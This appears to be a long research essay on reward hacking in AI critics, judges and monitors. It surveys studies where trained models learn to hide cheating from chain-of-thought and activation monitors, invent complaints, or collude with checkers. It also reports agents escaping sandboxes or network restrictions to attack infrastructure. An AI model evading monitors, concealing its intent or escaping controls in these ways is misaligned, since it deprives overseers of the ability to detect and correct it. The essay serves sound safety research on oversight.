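Balancing correct and incorrect solutions across the whole dataset doesn't remove every shortcut of this kind. If 80% of the geometry solutions and 20% of the algebra solutions are wrong, the totals can balance, but rejecting all geometry and accepting all algebra still earns an average reward of 0.8.

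*Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a critic less accurate even when its data are balanced. The critic was rewarded for correctly predicting whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve it, make it worse or have no effect. When the critic could reason in any format, training lowered its accuracy on a held-out set from 54.6% to 40.3%. Its analyses became shorter, and it began to rely on superficial shortcuts. When it had to compare the old and new programs on every item of a fixed list of criteria, training raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 60.7%. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't establish reward hacking, which would also require the critic's training reward to have risen. Still, a required format seems to help even when nothing checks what the critic writes in it.

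### Rewards for pleasing a rater

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a code critic it described in 2024, on human ratings of whole critiques. The content of a critique therefore affects its reward, but only as far as the rater can judge it. McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would struggle to check obscure complaints or notice serious bugs that a critique had missed.

OpenAI's solution was to plant bugs. A contractor edited a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle error, then described the error as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor also confirmed that an existing critic missed the error in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractor then rated critiques of the program, knowing of at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Ratings of critiques of unmodified programs were less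 consistent, and critics trained only on those ratings did much worse.

A planted bug helps the rater notice when the critic misses something, but it doesn't show whether the critic's other complaints are true. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to contain invented or trivial complaints. Suppose each comment independently has a 20% chance of identifying the planted bug and a 30% chance of being false. Going from two comments to ten raises the chance of catching the bug from 36% to 89%, but it also raises the average number of false comments from 0.6 to 3.

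OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. The system forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the program, then samples four ways to continue. The reward model from CriticGPT's training picks the best two, and each of these must quote and comment on a further passage. Four rounds produce 28 critiques, and the system returns the one that maximizes

$$\text{reward model's score}+\lambda\times\text{number of quoted passages}.$$

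If one critique scores 2.0 with two quotations and another scores 1.4 with five, the first wins at $\lambda=0.1$ (2.2 against 1.9) and the second wins at $\lambda=0.3$ (2.9 against 2.6). A developer can therefore choose between thorough and cautious reviews by changing $\lambda$, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for producing training data.

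CriticGPT isn't a clear case of overseer reward hacking. Without the search, the trained critic made fewer false complaints than ChatGPT but sometimes missed more bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its drafts caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false complaints.

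### Rewards for the right reasons

Newer methods replace the rater with an automatic comparison between the critic's review and an existing human review. In experiments by Zongqi Wang and colleagues, this produced much clearer cases of reward hacking.

The researchers first rewarded the critic for recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that it also made. The critic learned to write too many complaints, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark performance. They then switched to F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match the human's. In long runs, the critic began repeating the same complaint, and the reward for its reasons rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. To address this, they told the model making the comparison to check for repetition first.

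More elaborate scoring rules can leave similar openings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a checker to list the key points that a good critique of two answers should cover. If the critic covers $m$ of these correctly, misses $u$ and misstates $e$, the score for its reasons is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique that covers three of the four key points on a list scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it misstates the fourth. An invented complaint about something outside the list doesn't count as a match, an omission or a misstatement, so a critic could add ten of them and still score 0.86. The reward used by Binghai Wang and colleagues reduces the credit for good reasons that come after bad ones, so a critic can also add bad reasons after all its good ones without losing credit.

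Despite these gaps, rewarding reasons as well as verdicts seems to produce better overseers than rewarding verdicts alone. In Binghai Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on verdicts alone lowered agreement with human reasons, while multiplying the verdict reward by a reward for reasons raised it from 25% to 37%. Zongqi Wang and colleagues' 7B critic averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks when trained on verdicts alone and 63.4% when its reasons were rewarded too. (They report the second average as 64.8%, but their seven scores average 63.4%.) The verdict-only critic also relied more on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

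Researchers disagree about whether to reward good reasons when the verdict is wrong. Li and colleagues give no reward in that case because they expect critics to exploit it. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who train verifiers to find errors in generated images, point out that this wastes information. They show that if explanations are rewarded only when the verdict is right, which happens with probability $p$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training signal for explanations is at most $p$ times what it would be if verdicts and explanations were rewarded separately. A verifier that is right 60% of the time therefore loses at least 40% of that ratio.

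Separate rewards raised the scores of Zhang and colleagues' two verifiers from 66.1% to 66.8% and from 67.1% to 68.0%. Zongqi Wang and colleagues' average fell from 63.4% to 62.8% when they rewarded reasons regardless of the verdict. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues graded explanations with a fixed rule, and only on images known to contain an error, which left less to exploit. But all these differences are under one percentage point, so they may be noise.

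### Selecting an overseer by its score

An overseer can also overfit its reward when only its prompt is tuned. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 code directories that senior engineers had scored, the judge matched 80% of their scores exactly (12 of 15). With the same prompt, it matched 51.9% on the full set of 54 directories (28 of 54). If the judge still matched the original 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

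Part of a drop like this comes from the winner's curse, in which luck inflates the score of the candidate that ranks highest on a small test. If a developer tries 20 prompts that would each match 52% of labels in the long run, the best will match about 75% of the 15 cases on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will match at least 80%. These figures assume that each prompt's luck is independent. Real prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller.

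Wahi's figures can't show how much of the drop was overfitting. The engineers scored only the original 15 directories, while a model calibrated against their scores labeled the other 39. The judge may have matched the engineers better than it matched the model. The results also come from single runs.

The 51.9% may be slightly inflated because it is the best result from six versions of the prompt, which matched 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 of the 54 labels. The winning version made the judge write its reasons before its score. That is a sensible change, but it matched the labels of only three more directories than the original prompt did.

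An early prototype of the same system made a more serious mistake. A model that rewrites the judge's prompt replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the software couldn't read, so the software recorded a 3 on every scale. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. Training Yang and colleagues' verifier had a similar result, since it also produced a constant answer that scored better than actual judging.

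The standard protection is to choose the overseer using one set of cases and measure it on a separate, held-out set. Wahi does this where possible, but most of the held-out sets contain only four to eight cases, so one case changes the result by 12 to 25 points. That is enough to reveal a severe failure like the missing rubric, but not to tell reliably which of two reasonable prompts is better.

### Whether a second checker can solve the problem

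DeepSeek uses one model to check the complaints of another model, the critic, an approach known as meta-checking. The argument for it is that checking a complaint is easier than finding a flaw, so a checker can be reliable where a critic isn't. The checker's mistakes must also be reasonably independent of the critic's, or it will confirm flaws the critic made up. And since the checker can also be wrong, the chain of checkers must end in something that doesn't need another checker.

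Checking a specific factual complaint is very plausibly easier than finding the problem in the first place. If a critic reports that a program wrongly accepts `/safedir_old/passwords`, a checker only has to test that path, whereas finding the bug means thinking about every path a user might supply. Shao and colleagues also report that models learn meta-verification from fewer examples than verification requires.

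Judging whether a complaint matters seems to be much harder. Zongqi Wang and colleagues asked three models whether 49 critiques of ordinary chatbot answers were sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49%, and GPT-4o mini 27%. A score of 27% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so GPT-4o mini must have been consistently wrong in some direction. When the models instead compared the main points of each critique with a human reviewer's, their accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small, and unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, none of these models was trained for the task. But the results suggest that general-purpose models judge critiques poorly unless they have a human reviewer's critique to compare against.

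Meta-checking also does little about flaws that a critic fails to mention. A critique with one true but trivial complaint can pass a check that tests whether its complaints are real. DeepSeek's reward covers part of this gap by comparing the verifier's score with the mathematicians' score, because a verifier that misses a fatal flaw will usually give the wrong score.

**The checker's errors are independent.** Suppose a critic invents a flaw in 10% of its reviews, and the checker wrongly confirms 10% of invented flaws. If their errors are independent, 1% of reviews contain an invented flaw that passes the check. If the checker shares all of the critic's misconceptions, it confirms every invented flaw and the figure stays at 10%.

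The available evidence suggests that verifiers share errors often enough to matter. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a verifier that compares medical answers with official guidelines. An audit found that fewer than half of its objections identified real errors. In 113 cases, a second verifier raised the same false objection, so agreement between two models isn't enough to confirm an objection. The count alone doesn't measure how correlated the verifiers' errors were, because that also depends on how often each was wrong separately.

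Common design choices make a checker less likely to be independent of the model it checks. DeepSeek's final verifier can use the same weights for both verification and meta-verification. In *EnGRICH*, the critic and the checker are small add-ons to copies of the same underlying model. A majority vote among several runs of one checker reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove an error that appears in every run.

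Training then weakens any initial independence, because the critic learns to exploit the checker just as a generator learns to exploit a fixed judge. Zongqi Wang and colleagues saw this kind of decline in a model that predicts how well a critique would match a human's. The model's accuracy fell steadily during the critic's training when they froze it, but held up when they kept updating it on the critic's latest critiques, using examples that also had human critiques.

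**For some tasks, the chain can end in a fixed rule.** When one of Zhang and colleagues' verifiers rejects an image, it draws a box around the error. Its reward is the area shared by that box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. This worked about as well as having a language model compare written explanations, with final scores of 66.1% against 66.2% for one verifier and 67.1% against 67.0% for the other. The verifier can't exploit this rule through wording, but the rule requires someone to have marked the correct boxes, and it doesn't show whether the verifier understood what was wrong.

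The chain can also end in the result the developer cares about. Wahi's system uses a language model to review proposed changes to prompts, then runs the changed prompt and reverses any change that lowers the score. Over about 50 rounds, it reversed six changes, all of which the reviewing model had approved. One of these changes had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This test is reliable only if the score is, as the missing rubric showed.

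For open-ended writing or difficult proofs, the final check is usually human judgment, and developers try to use as little of it as possible. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples in *EnGRICH* have human critiques. On the rest, the checker is rewarded when its lists of key points rank critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. The checker therefore learns partly from verdicts, though it is meant to supply what verdicts leave out.

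DeepSeek removed human labeling from its last two rounds of training. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and the meta-verifier voted on any problems they reported. A proof got a low score if enough of the harshest analyses survived the vote and full marks if no reported problem did, while unclear cases were discarded. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they don't give figures. If every analysis misses a flaw in a proof, this procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier earns full reward for missing the flaw too.

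## Models trained against a monitor

When a monitor's alarms reduce the reward, a generator that cheats can stop cheating, keep cheating in ways the monitor already misses, or change so that the monitor no longer detects cheating it used to catch.

A drop in alarms doesn't show whether a generator has stopped cheating or learned to evade the monitor. Suppose a generator cheats on 60 tasks out of 100 and the monitor flags 54 of those 60. After some training, the monitor flags only 2. The generator may now cheat on only 2 tasks, or it may still cheat on 60 and escape notice on 58. It can evade the monitor by moving into an existing blind spot or by creating a new one. Developers can search for existing blind spots before training starts, but new ones appear only during training.

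### Penalizing the reasoning text

Reasoning models work through a task in a written chain of thought before acting, and they often openly state plans to cheat there. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how Bowen Baker and colleagues used this text first to monitor a model and then to train one. Their agent, from the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, received partly written code repositories and had to make all the unit tests pass. The monitor was GPT-4o, adapted only by a prompt, and it caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions. During training, the agent found two exploits that worked in nearly all the environments, and the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them.

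They then tried lowering the agent's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly. But the monitor caught almost none of the remaining cheating, because the agent no longer revealed its intent in its chain of thought. For example, if cheating fell from 60% of tasks to 40% while the monitor's detection rate fell from 95% to 5%, alarms would drop from 57% of tasks to 2%. A developer relying on the alarms would think the problem was nearly solved, even though two-thirds of the cheating remained.

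Concealment was easier in the penalized runs because the monitor saw the chain of thought but not the actions, a restriction the researchers chose so that they could study this kind of supervision in isolation. A monitor that also read the code would presumably have caught some of the remaining cheating. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty can make reasoning text uninformative, but it doesn't measure how much cheating would get past a complete monitoring system.

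OpenAI reports that light optimization pressure on the chain of thought can make a model both more capable and better behaved. But it is hard to tell when the pressure is no longer light, because the monitor flags just as little when a model has begun to hide its intent as when it has stopped misbehaving. Baker and colleagues recommended against strong pressure on the reasoning text of frontier models. They suggested that a company that doesn't want users to see raw reasoning could use a separate model to summarize or clean it up.

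### Supervising only the output

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways that training can distort a model's reasoning text even when it penalizes only what a monitor finds in the final output.

A generator uses the same weights to produce its reasoning and its output. If it learns to make its outputs look safe, it may therefore write safe-looking reasoning too, even though training never penalized the reasoning.

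The order of the text also matters, because the generator writes its reasoning first and the output depends on it. Suppose the output passes the monitor 80% of the time after reasoning that doesn't mention an exploit and 40% of the time after reasoning that does. Reasoning that leaves out the exploit then earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common. This is harmless if the generator isn't using an exploit, but it is a problem if the output only looks safe. Drori and colleagues introduced a countermeasure for each of the two effects, and together these gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability (how well an overseer can detect misbehavior) than ordinary training.

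Concealment learned on one task can also show up on others. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites experiments in which supervising only a model's outputs led it to hide its reasoning on tasks outside its training. A small Qwen model trained with direct penalties on its chain of thought also kept exploiting its reward on tasks it had never trained on, including medical questions, while the monitor's detection rate stayed near zero. These results were the clearest from four runs, so they show that concealment can carry over, but not how often. If it is common, a penalty meant for one narrow kind of cheating could weaken monitoring everywhere the model is used.

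### Why monitors that tested well failed in training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give the most detailed account of which monitors survive training. They built three tasks with a loophole in the reward:

| Task | What earned reward | How the generator exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the tests with its own |
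| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing instead with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
| Biography | Scores for detail, correctness and quality, with detail counted twice | Inventing facts |

The generator, Qwen3-4B, discovered each exploit without prompting or special preparation. In the biography task, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims supported by a Wikipedia article fell from 23% to 11%. Wong and colleagues ran every setup with ten random seeds. They switched off the chain of thought, so their monitors could use only the output and the internal activations.

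They trained the generator against two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's activations. It had learned from examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination that came from outside the three tasks. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model that rated the output for signs of reward hacking. In the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking under either monitor.

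Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and improved the generator's coding at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A generator can't learn to exploit random errors, because no feature of its output makes them more likely.

A short calculation shows when hacking pays. An exploit earns 3.5 points and loses 3 if the monitor flags it. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more if it solves the problem, but the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. With a monitor of accuracy $a$ and a generator that solves a share $s$ of problems, the average rewards are

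$$\text{hacking: } 3.5-3a\qquad\qquad\text{trying: } 0.5+3s-3(1-a).$$

The generator was solving about 35% of problems when it began hacking. Wong and colleagues report that, at that solve rate and with a 90% accurate monitor, hacking earns 0.8 and trying earns 1.25. The two are equal when $a=1-s/2$, where $a$ is the monitor's accuracy and $s$ is the solve rate, so the monitor must be more than about 82.5% accurate for trying to earn more than hacking.

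The real probe fell short of this before any evasion occurred. In a static test on coding outputs it was 76% accurate, but it caught only 51% of the exploits and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other programs. Against such a monitor, hacking earns a reward of about 1.97 and trying earns about 1.26, so the generator only had to learn that cheating usually worked. But hacking leads by a similar margin (1.40 against 0.65) under the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, and that monitor did at least as well as the probe. Errors that follow a pattern therefore seem to do some extra harm.

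To see how the probe failed, Wong and colleagues ran it twice on the same text, once on the activations of the trained generator and once on those of the original model. If both scores are low, the text falls into a blind spot the probe had from the start. If only the trained generator's score is low, its internal representations have shifted. In all the runs with a probe penalty, the generator first cheated through existing blind spots. Its representations shifted after cheating had become its dominant behavior, an order that an evaluation at the end of training would have missed.

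The shift is the more worrying of the two, because it could disable other activation-reading tools without leaving any sign in the text. It is also somewhat surprising, because the penalty is a number attached to a finished answer and carries no direct information about how to change the activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) had found such shifts when training adjusted the weights directly through the probe. Contrary to that work, Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary penalty is enough to cause them.

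Exploits that fooled the language-model monitor were more likely than those it caught to come with material that made them look legitimate. Several kinds of this material became more common in runs with the monitor than in runs without it. Each kind correlated only weakly with the monitor's mistakes, so none explains much of the failure by itself.

Four language models scored about equally as monitors in the static test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Generators trained against GLM 5.1 also solved more test problems honestly (19.4%) than those trained against Qwen3 235B (12.7%). Letting the monitor reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

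Replacing a monitor after training is only a partial remedy. In three training runs against Qwen3 235B, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other models not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. These models shared most of the monitor's new blind spots, so a developer who had reserved one for an independent audit would have had a much weaker auditor than its static accuracy suggested.

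Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on exploits from three earlier coding runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, no hacking emerged and the representations didn't shift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but the representations shifted about as far as they had with the original probe. The generators in these seven runs had learned to evade the monitor but gained little by doing so, and a developer who measured only hacking would have considered the runs successful.

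### Suppression against evasion

A monitor's penalties have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. But the more of the reward they make up, the more the generator learns to lower the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues measured this balance as "monitor reward dominance", the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps. They varied it by changing the size of the penalty, the alarm threshold, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score or was all-or-nothing.

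Higher dominance was associated with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) and, more weakly, with larger shifts in representation under probe monitoring (a correlation of magnitude 0.24). At low dominance, small or rare penalties had no effect, and the generator learned to cheat without needing to evade the monitor. At high dominance, when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and worth twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs collapsed. In those runs the generator returned only incorrect programs, lowering its score on the probe at the expense of correctness.

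Discarding flagged answers puts less pressure on the generator to evade the monitor than penalizing them does. Under GRPO, for example, a group of four programs might contain an honest failure with a reward of 0.5, an honest success with 3.5, an exploit the monitor misses, also with 3.5, and an exploit the monitor flags, which a penalty reduces to 0.5. The average reward is 2, so before any scaling the update pushes the missed exploit up by 1.5 and the flagged one down by 1.5. If the developer discards the flagged exploit instead, the average of the other three is 2.5. The update still pushes the missed exploit up, by 1, but no longer contrasts it with a flagged one.

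The results fit this arithmetic. Discarding answers flagged by a probe eliminated the shift in representations, but generators still learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. Discarding brought no benefit when the monitor was a language model.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. When the original model could solve 20% of the training problems, all ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking. When it could solve 49%, 60% of them did, and hacking began later. This may be because a higher solve rate lowers the accuracy a monitor needs. In the expected-reward calculation, raising the solve rate from 35% to 49% lowers that accuracy from 82.5% to about 75.5%. Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the runs on easy problems to check whether hacking was only delayed, and the results barely changed.

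They then applied these lessons to the other two tasks by lowering the alarm threshold, replacing some hard problems with easier ones, and either using a more capable language model or switching the probe from penalties to discarding. In medical chat, the original probe hadn't reduced sycophancy. The improved one cut it by 22.4 percentage points, back to the level of a generator trained without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved language-model monitor cut sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing performance.

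In a static test, that probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also flagged 48% of the others, so training discarded many good answers. The small loss of performance suggests that this was tolerable here, but it might not be where good answers are rare or hard to produce.

The biography results are more mixed. The improved language-model monitor cut the share of hacked biographies by 86.2 percentage points, which Wong and colleagues describe as full suppression. But they count a biography as hacked only if fewer than 20% of its claims are supported and its detail score is very high. Only 32% of the claims made by the generator trained with this monitor were still supported, compared with 49% for a generator whose reward never overvalued detail. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data but about 30% of those that emerged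 during reinforcement learning.

All of these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model that wrote no reasoning, on tasks whose loopholes the researchers knew in advance. They also set some of the alarm thresholds using examples from those tasks, and a developer looking for an unknown exploit has no such examples.

### Should developers ever train against a monitor?

OpenAI's advice concerned strong pressure on reasoning text. A broader rule would forbid developers from training against any monitor they rely on. The argument for this rule has four premises.

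First, penalizing a generator for triggering alarms rewards it for avoiding them by any means. This is true by construction for any monitor that makes mistakes.

The next premise is that generators find ways to evade monitors. The OpenAI experiment and the coding runs by Wong and colleagues show that they can, with monitors that read reasoning text, outputs and activations. In both experiments, the models learned to evade through ordinary reinforcement of whatever scored well, without setting out to deceive anyone.

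The argument also requires that the monitor's own scores can't show that it has failed. Zhou and Tao provide the clearest evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. The generator could earn full reward by passing only the visible test. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the generator had settled on its answer, because this exploit needs no working out. In all six runs against these monitors, the median suspicion score ended at zero. Yet in three of the runs, 9% to 16% of the final programs passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, and in the other three, 88% to 94% did. For each monitor, the runs differed only in their random seed. In the runs with heavy cheating, the exploit became apparent only after the part of the reasoning that the monitors examined.

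A third monitor, a probe, passed the static test but failed during training because the software read the activations at a different point in the text. The probe's score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, so a developer watching it would have seen no sign of cheating. All three runs ended with at least 95% of programs cheating.

The last premise is that developers have other ways to remove misbehavior they know about, such as fixing the faulty tests, but few ways to discover misbehavior they don't know about. Training against the monitor weakens one of those few ways in order to remove misbehavior that developers could remove by other means. Replacing the monitor doesn't fully repair the damage, because a model that learns to evade one monitor also partly evades others.

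This argument holds even if evasion is unlikely. If nine in ten training runs ended in honest behavior, a developer who couldn't identify the tenth would still have to put less trust in the absence of flags from the monitor in every run.

Developers may be able to make honesty easier to learn than cheating. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that honest behavior emerges when the penalties for alarms and for moving away from the starting model are both high enough. A plausible explanation is that a generator that rarely cheats at first has to change once to start cheating and again to hide it, and the second penalty makes both changes harder. Zhou and Tao ran their own experiments under conditions where the *Atlas* had found cheating and evasion to be common, with little penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their discouraging results are therefore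 compatible with the *Atlas*'s finding.

This reply shows that evasion isn't inevitable, but it leaves open how a developer would know the penalties were high enough. The collapsed runs in Wong and colleagues' experiments are a reason not to simply raise the penalty for alarms. To confirm that a run produced an honest model, someone has to check the model's behavior against ground truth.

Another reply is to predict which rewards will damage the reasoning text. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) ask how a reward on the chain of thought relates to the reward on the outcome. A reward for passing tests by any means conflicts with a penalty for mentioning cheating, because the generator gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. A preference for reasoning in English would ordinarily be orthogonal, since the generator can satisfy it without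 losing any task reward. Zhou and Tao report that, in this work, conflicting rewards could preserve the unwanted behavior while suppressing discussion of it.

The distinction explains why some pressure on reasoning text may do little harm, but to apply it, a developer has to know whether the task still rewards hidden misbehavior. If the developer knows of such a loophole, fixing it is usually better than penalizing the model for mentioning it. Monitors are most valuable against loopholes nobody has found, and in those cases the developer can only guess whether the task rewards hidden misbehavior.

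A third reply is that a monitor comes under pressure even when developers don't train against it. Drori and colleagues found that output penalties can change the reasoning text. Even using a monitor only to find bugs exerts some selection, because developers fix the exploits it catches and leave those it misses. But this pressure is far weaker than a penalty on every answer, so it is a poor reason to start training against the monitor.

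On this evidence, the rule is sound for reasoning text in any task that may still reward cheating, because the text is unusually informative and the damage is hard to see. It is too strict for monitors of outputs when developers can take a random sample of the answers the monitor passed and check them against ground truth. Any evasion would be among those answers, so developers can detect it this way, and the better designs in the medical task did reduce misbehavior.

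### Random audits and concealment

Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement, where stricter inspection leads offenders to hide their offenses better. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action, and decides how much effort to spend on concealing the unauthorized one. The developer chooses how often to audit and how large the penalty is.

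Suppose an unauthorized action gains the agent 10 points and the penalty for being caught is 20. An audit always finds the evidence unless the agent conceals it. Concealment lowers the agent's score by 2 points and reduces the chance that an audit finds the evidence to 30%. If the developer audits 10% of actions, the agent loses an average of 2 points without concealment and 2.6 with it, so it doesn't conceal the evidence. If the developer audits 20%, the average losses are 4 and 3.2, so concealment becomes worthwhile. The agent still gains by misbehaving, and doubling the audits has reduced the chance of catching it from 10% to 6%.

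A larger penalty solves this. At an audit rate of 10%, a penalty of 267 points makes the unauthorized action unprofitable with or without concealment. In general, the audit probability $p$ has to satisfy

$$p\ \ge\ \max_{c}\ \frac{g-k(c)}{S\,\delta(c)},$$

where $g$ is the gain, $k(c)$ the cost of concealment effort $c$, $\delta(c)$ the chance that an audit still finds the evidence, and $S$ the penalty. The maximum runs over every level of concealment that leaves the agent a net gain. If the agent can erase all the evidence for 2 points, $\delta$ is zero and the requirement is infinite. The agent then keeps 8 points whatever the penalty and however frequent the audits.

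Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance which actions the developer will audit, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If agents can destroy the evidence, the developer has to make concealment harder or make violations less profitable, for example by giving credit for stopping.

Gans and Holden apply these conditions to an incident in July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular vulnerabilities and submit the answers they found. Many already had the answers through unauthorized means, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and kept attacking systems to find ways to defeat it. OpenAI's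 grader performed no such check. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty they anticipated was disqualification, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse than giving up. Because the main evidence survived the agents' attempts to alter it, Gans and Holden blame the size of the penalty and the use of a grader fixed in advance, which gave the agents something they could try to learn about.

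The advice to raise penalties applies only partly to training. An agent in this model knows and weighs the odds, whereas reinforcement learning repeats whatever scored well. GRPO scales rewards by their spread within each group, so if one of eight otherwise equal answers is flagged, the update suppresses it just as strongly whether the penalty is 3 points or 300. If the other seven differ in quality, a huge penalty makes those differences almost disappear after scaling, and the generator learns little about the task. Gans and Holden also caution that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its actions. Their point about evidence applies better to training. A record that the agent can't alter, such as a log on a separate machine, remains useful however training has shaped the agent.

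### How easily overseers can monitor current systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute conclude that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

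One of these properties is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), reports that in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

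Both changes can also occur without training against a monitor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the same two abilities at OpenAI. Models can do more without written reasoning when they are better at predicting text or have certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues expect reasoning text to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. If they are right, a developer who never penalizes the chain of thought avoids only one of the causes of declining monitorability.

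AISI also tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to Ifeng Tech, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A more recent unnamed model reached 32%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. The pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 tested, which had its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core means of stopping agents before they cause harm, but the institute sees no sign that the trend toward harder monitoring will reverse by itself.

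## Collusion between generator and checker

In collusion, unlike in monitor evasion, the checker benefits too, because the two models settle on behavior that earns both of them more reward than honest work and honest checking would. Defining collusion by rewards rather than intentions is practical because a developer can often work out from the reward rules whether a joint strategy would benefit both models, but has no reliable way to determine a model's intentions.

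Suppose a generator writes the faulty prefix check that lets in `/safedir_old/passwords`, and a second model approves it. The approval would look the same in each of three cases. If the developer rewards both models for every approval, they may be following a joint strategy, and the developer should change the rewards. Their errors may instead be correlated, for example because both learned from the same tutorials that a prefix check is safe. Or the code may carry a signal, such as an odd pattern of variable names, that the checker responds to and a human reader overlooks. A hidden signal like this isn't collusion by itself, but it can make a joint strategy possible.

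### Failing in a way that is easy to judge

A joint strategy is easiest to see when one model is both generator and checker. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. As a generator, the model earns 1 for a program that passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. As a verifier, it scores both programs in a pair and earns more the closer its scores are to the test results. The two rewards have equal weight.

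Singh and colleagues warn of an "empty solution loop". If the verifier trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the generator may start to write empty or trivially wrong programs. The verifier easily recognizes these as wrong and gets a high reward.

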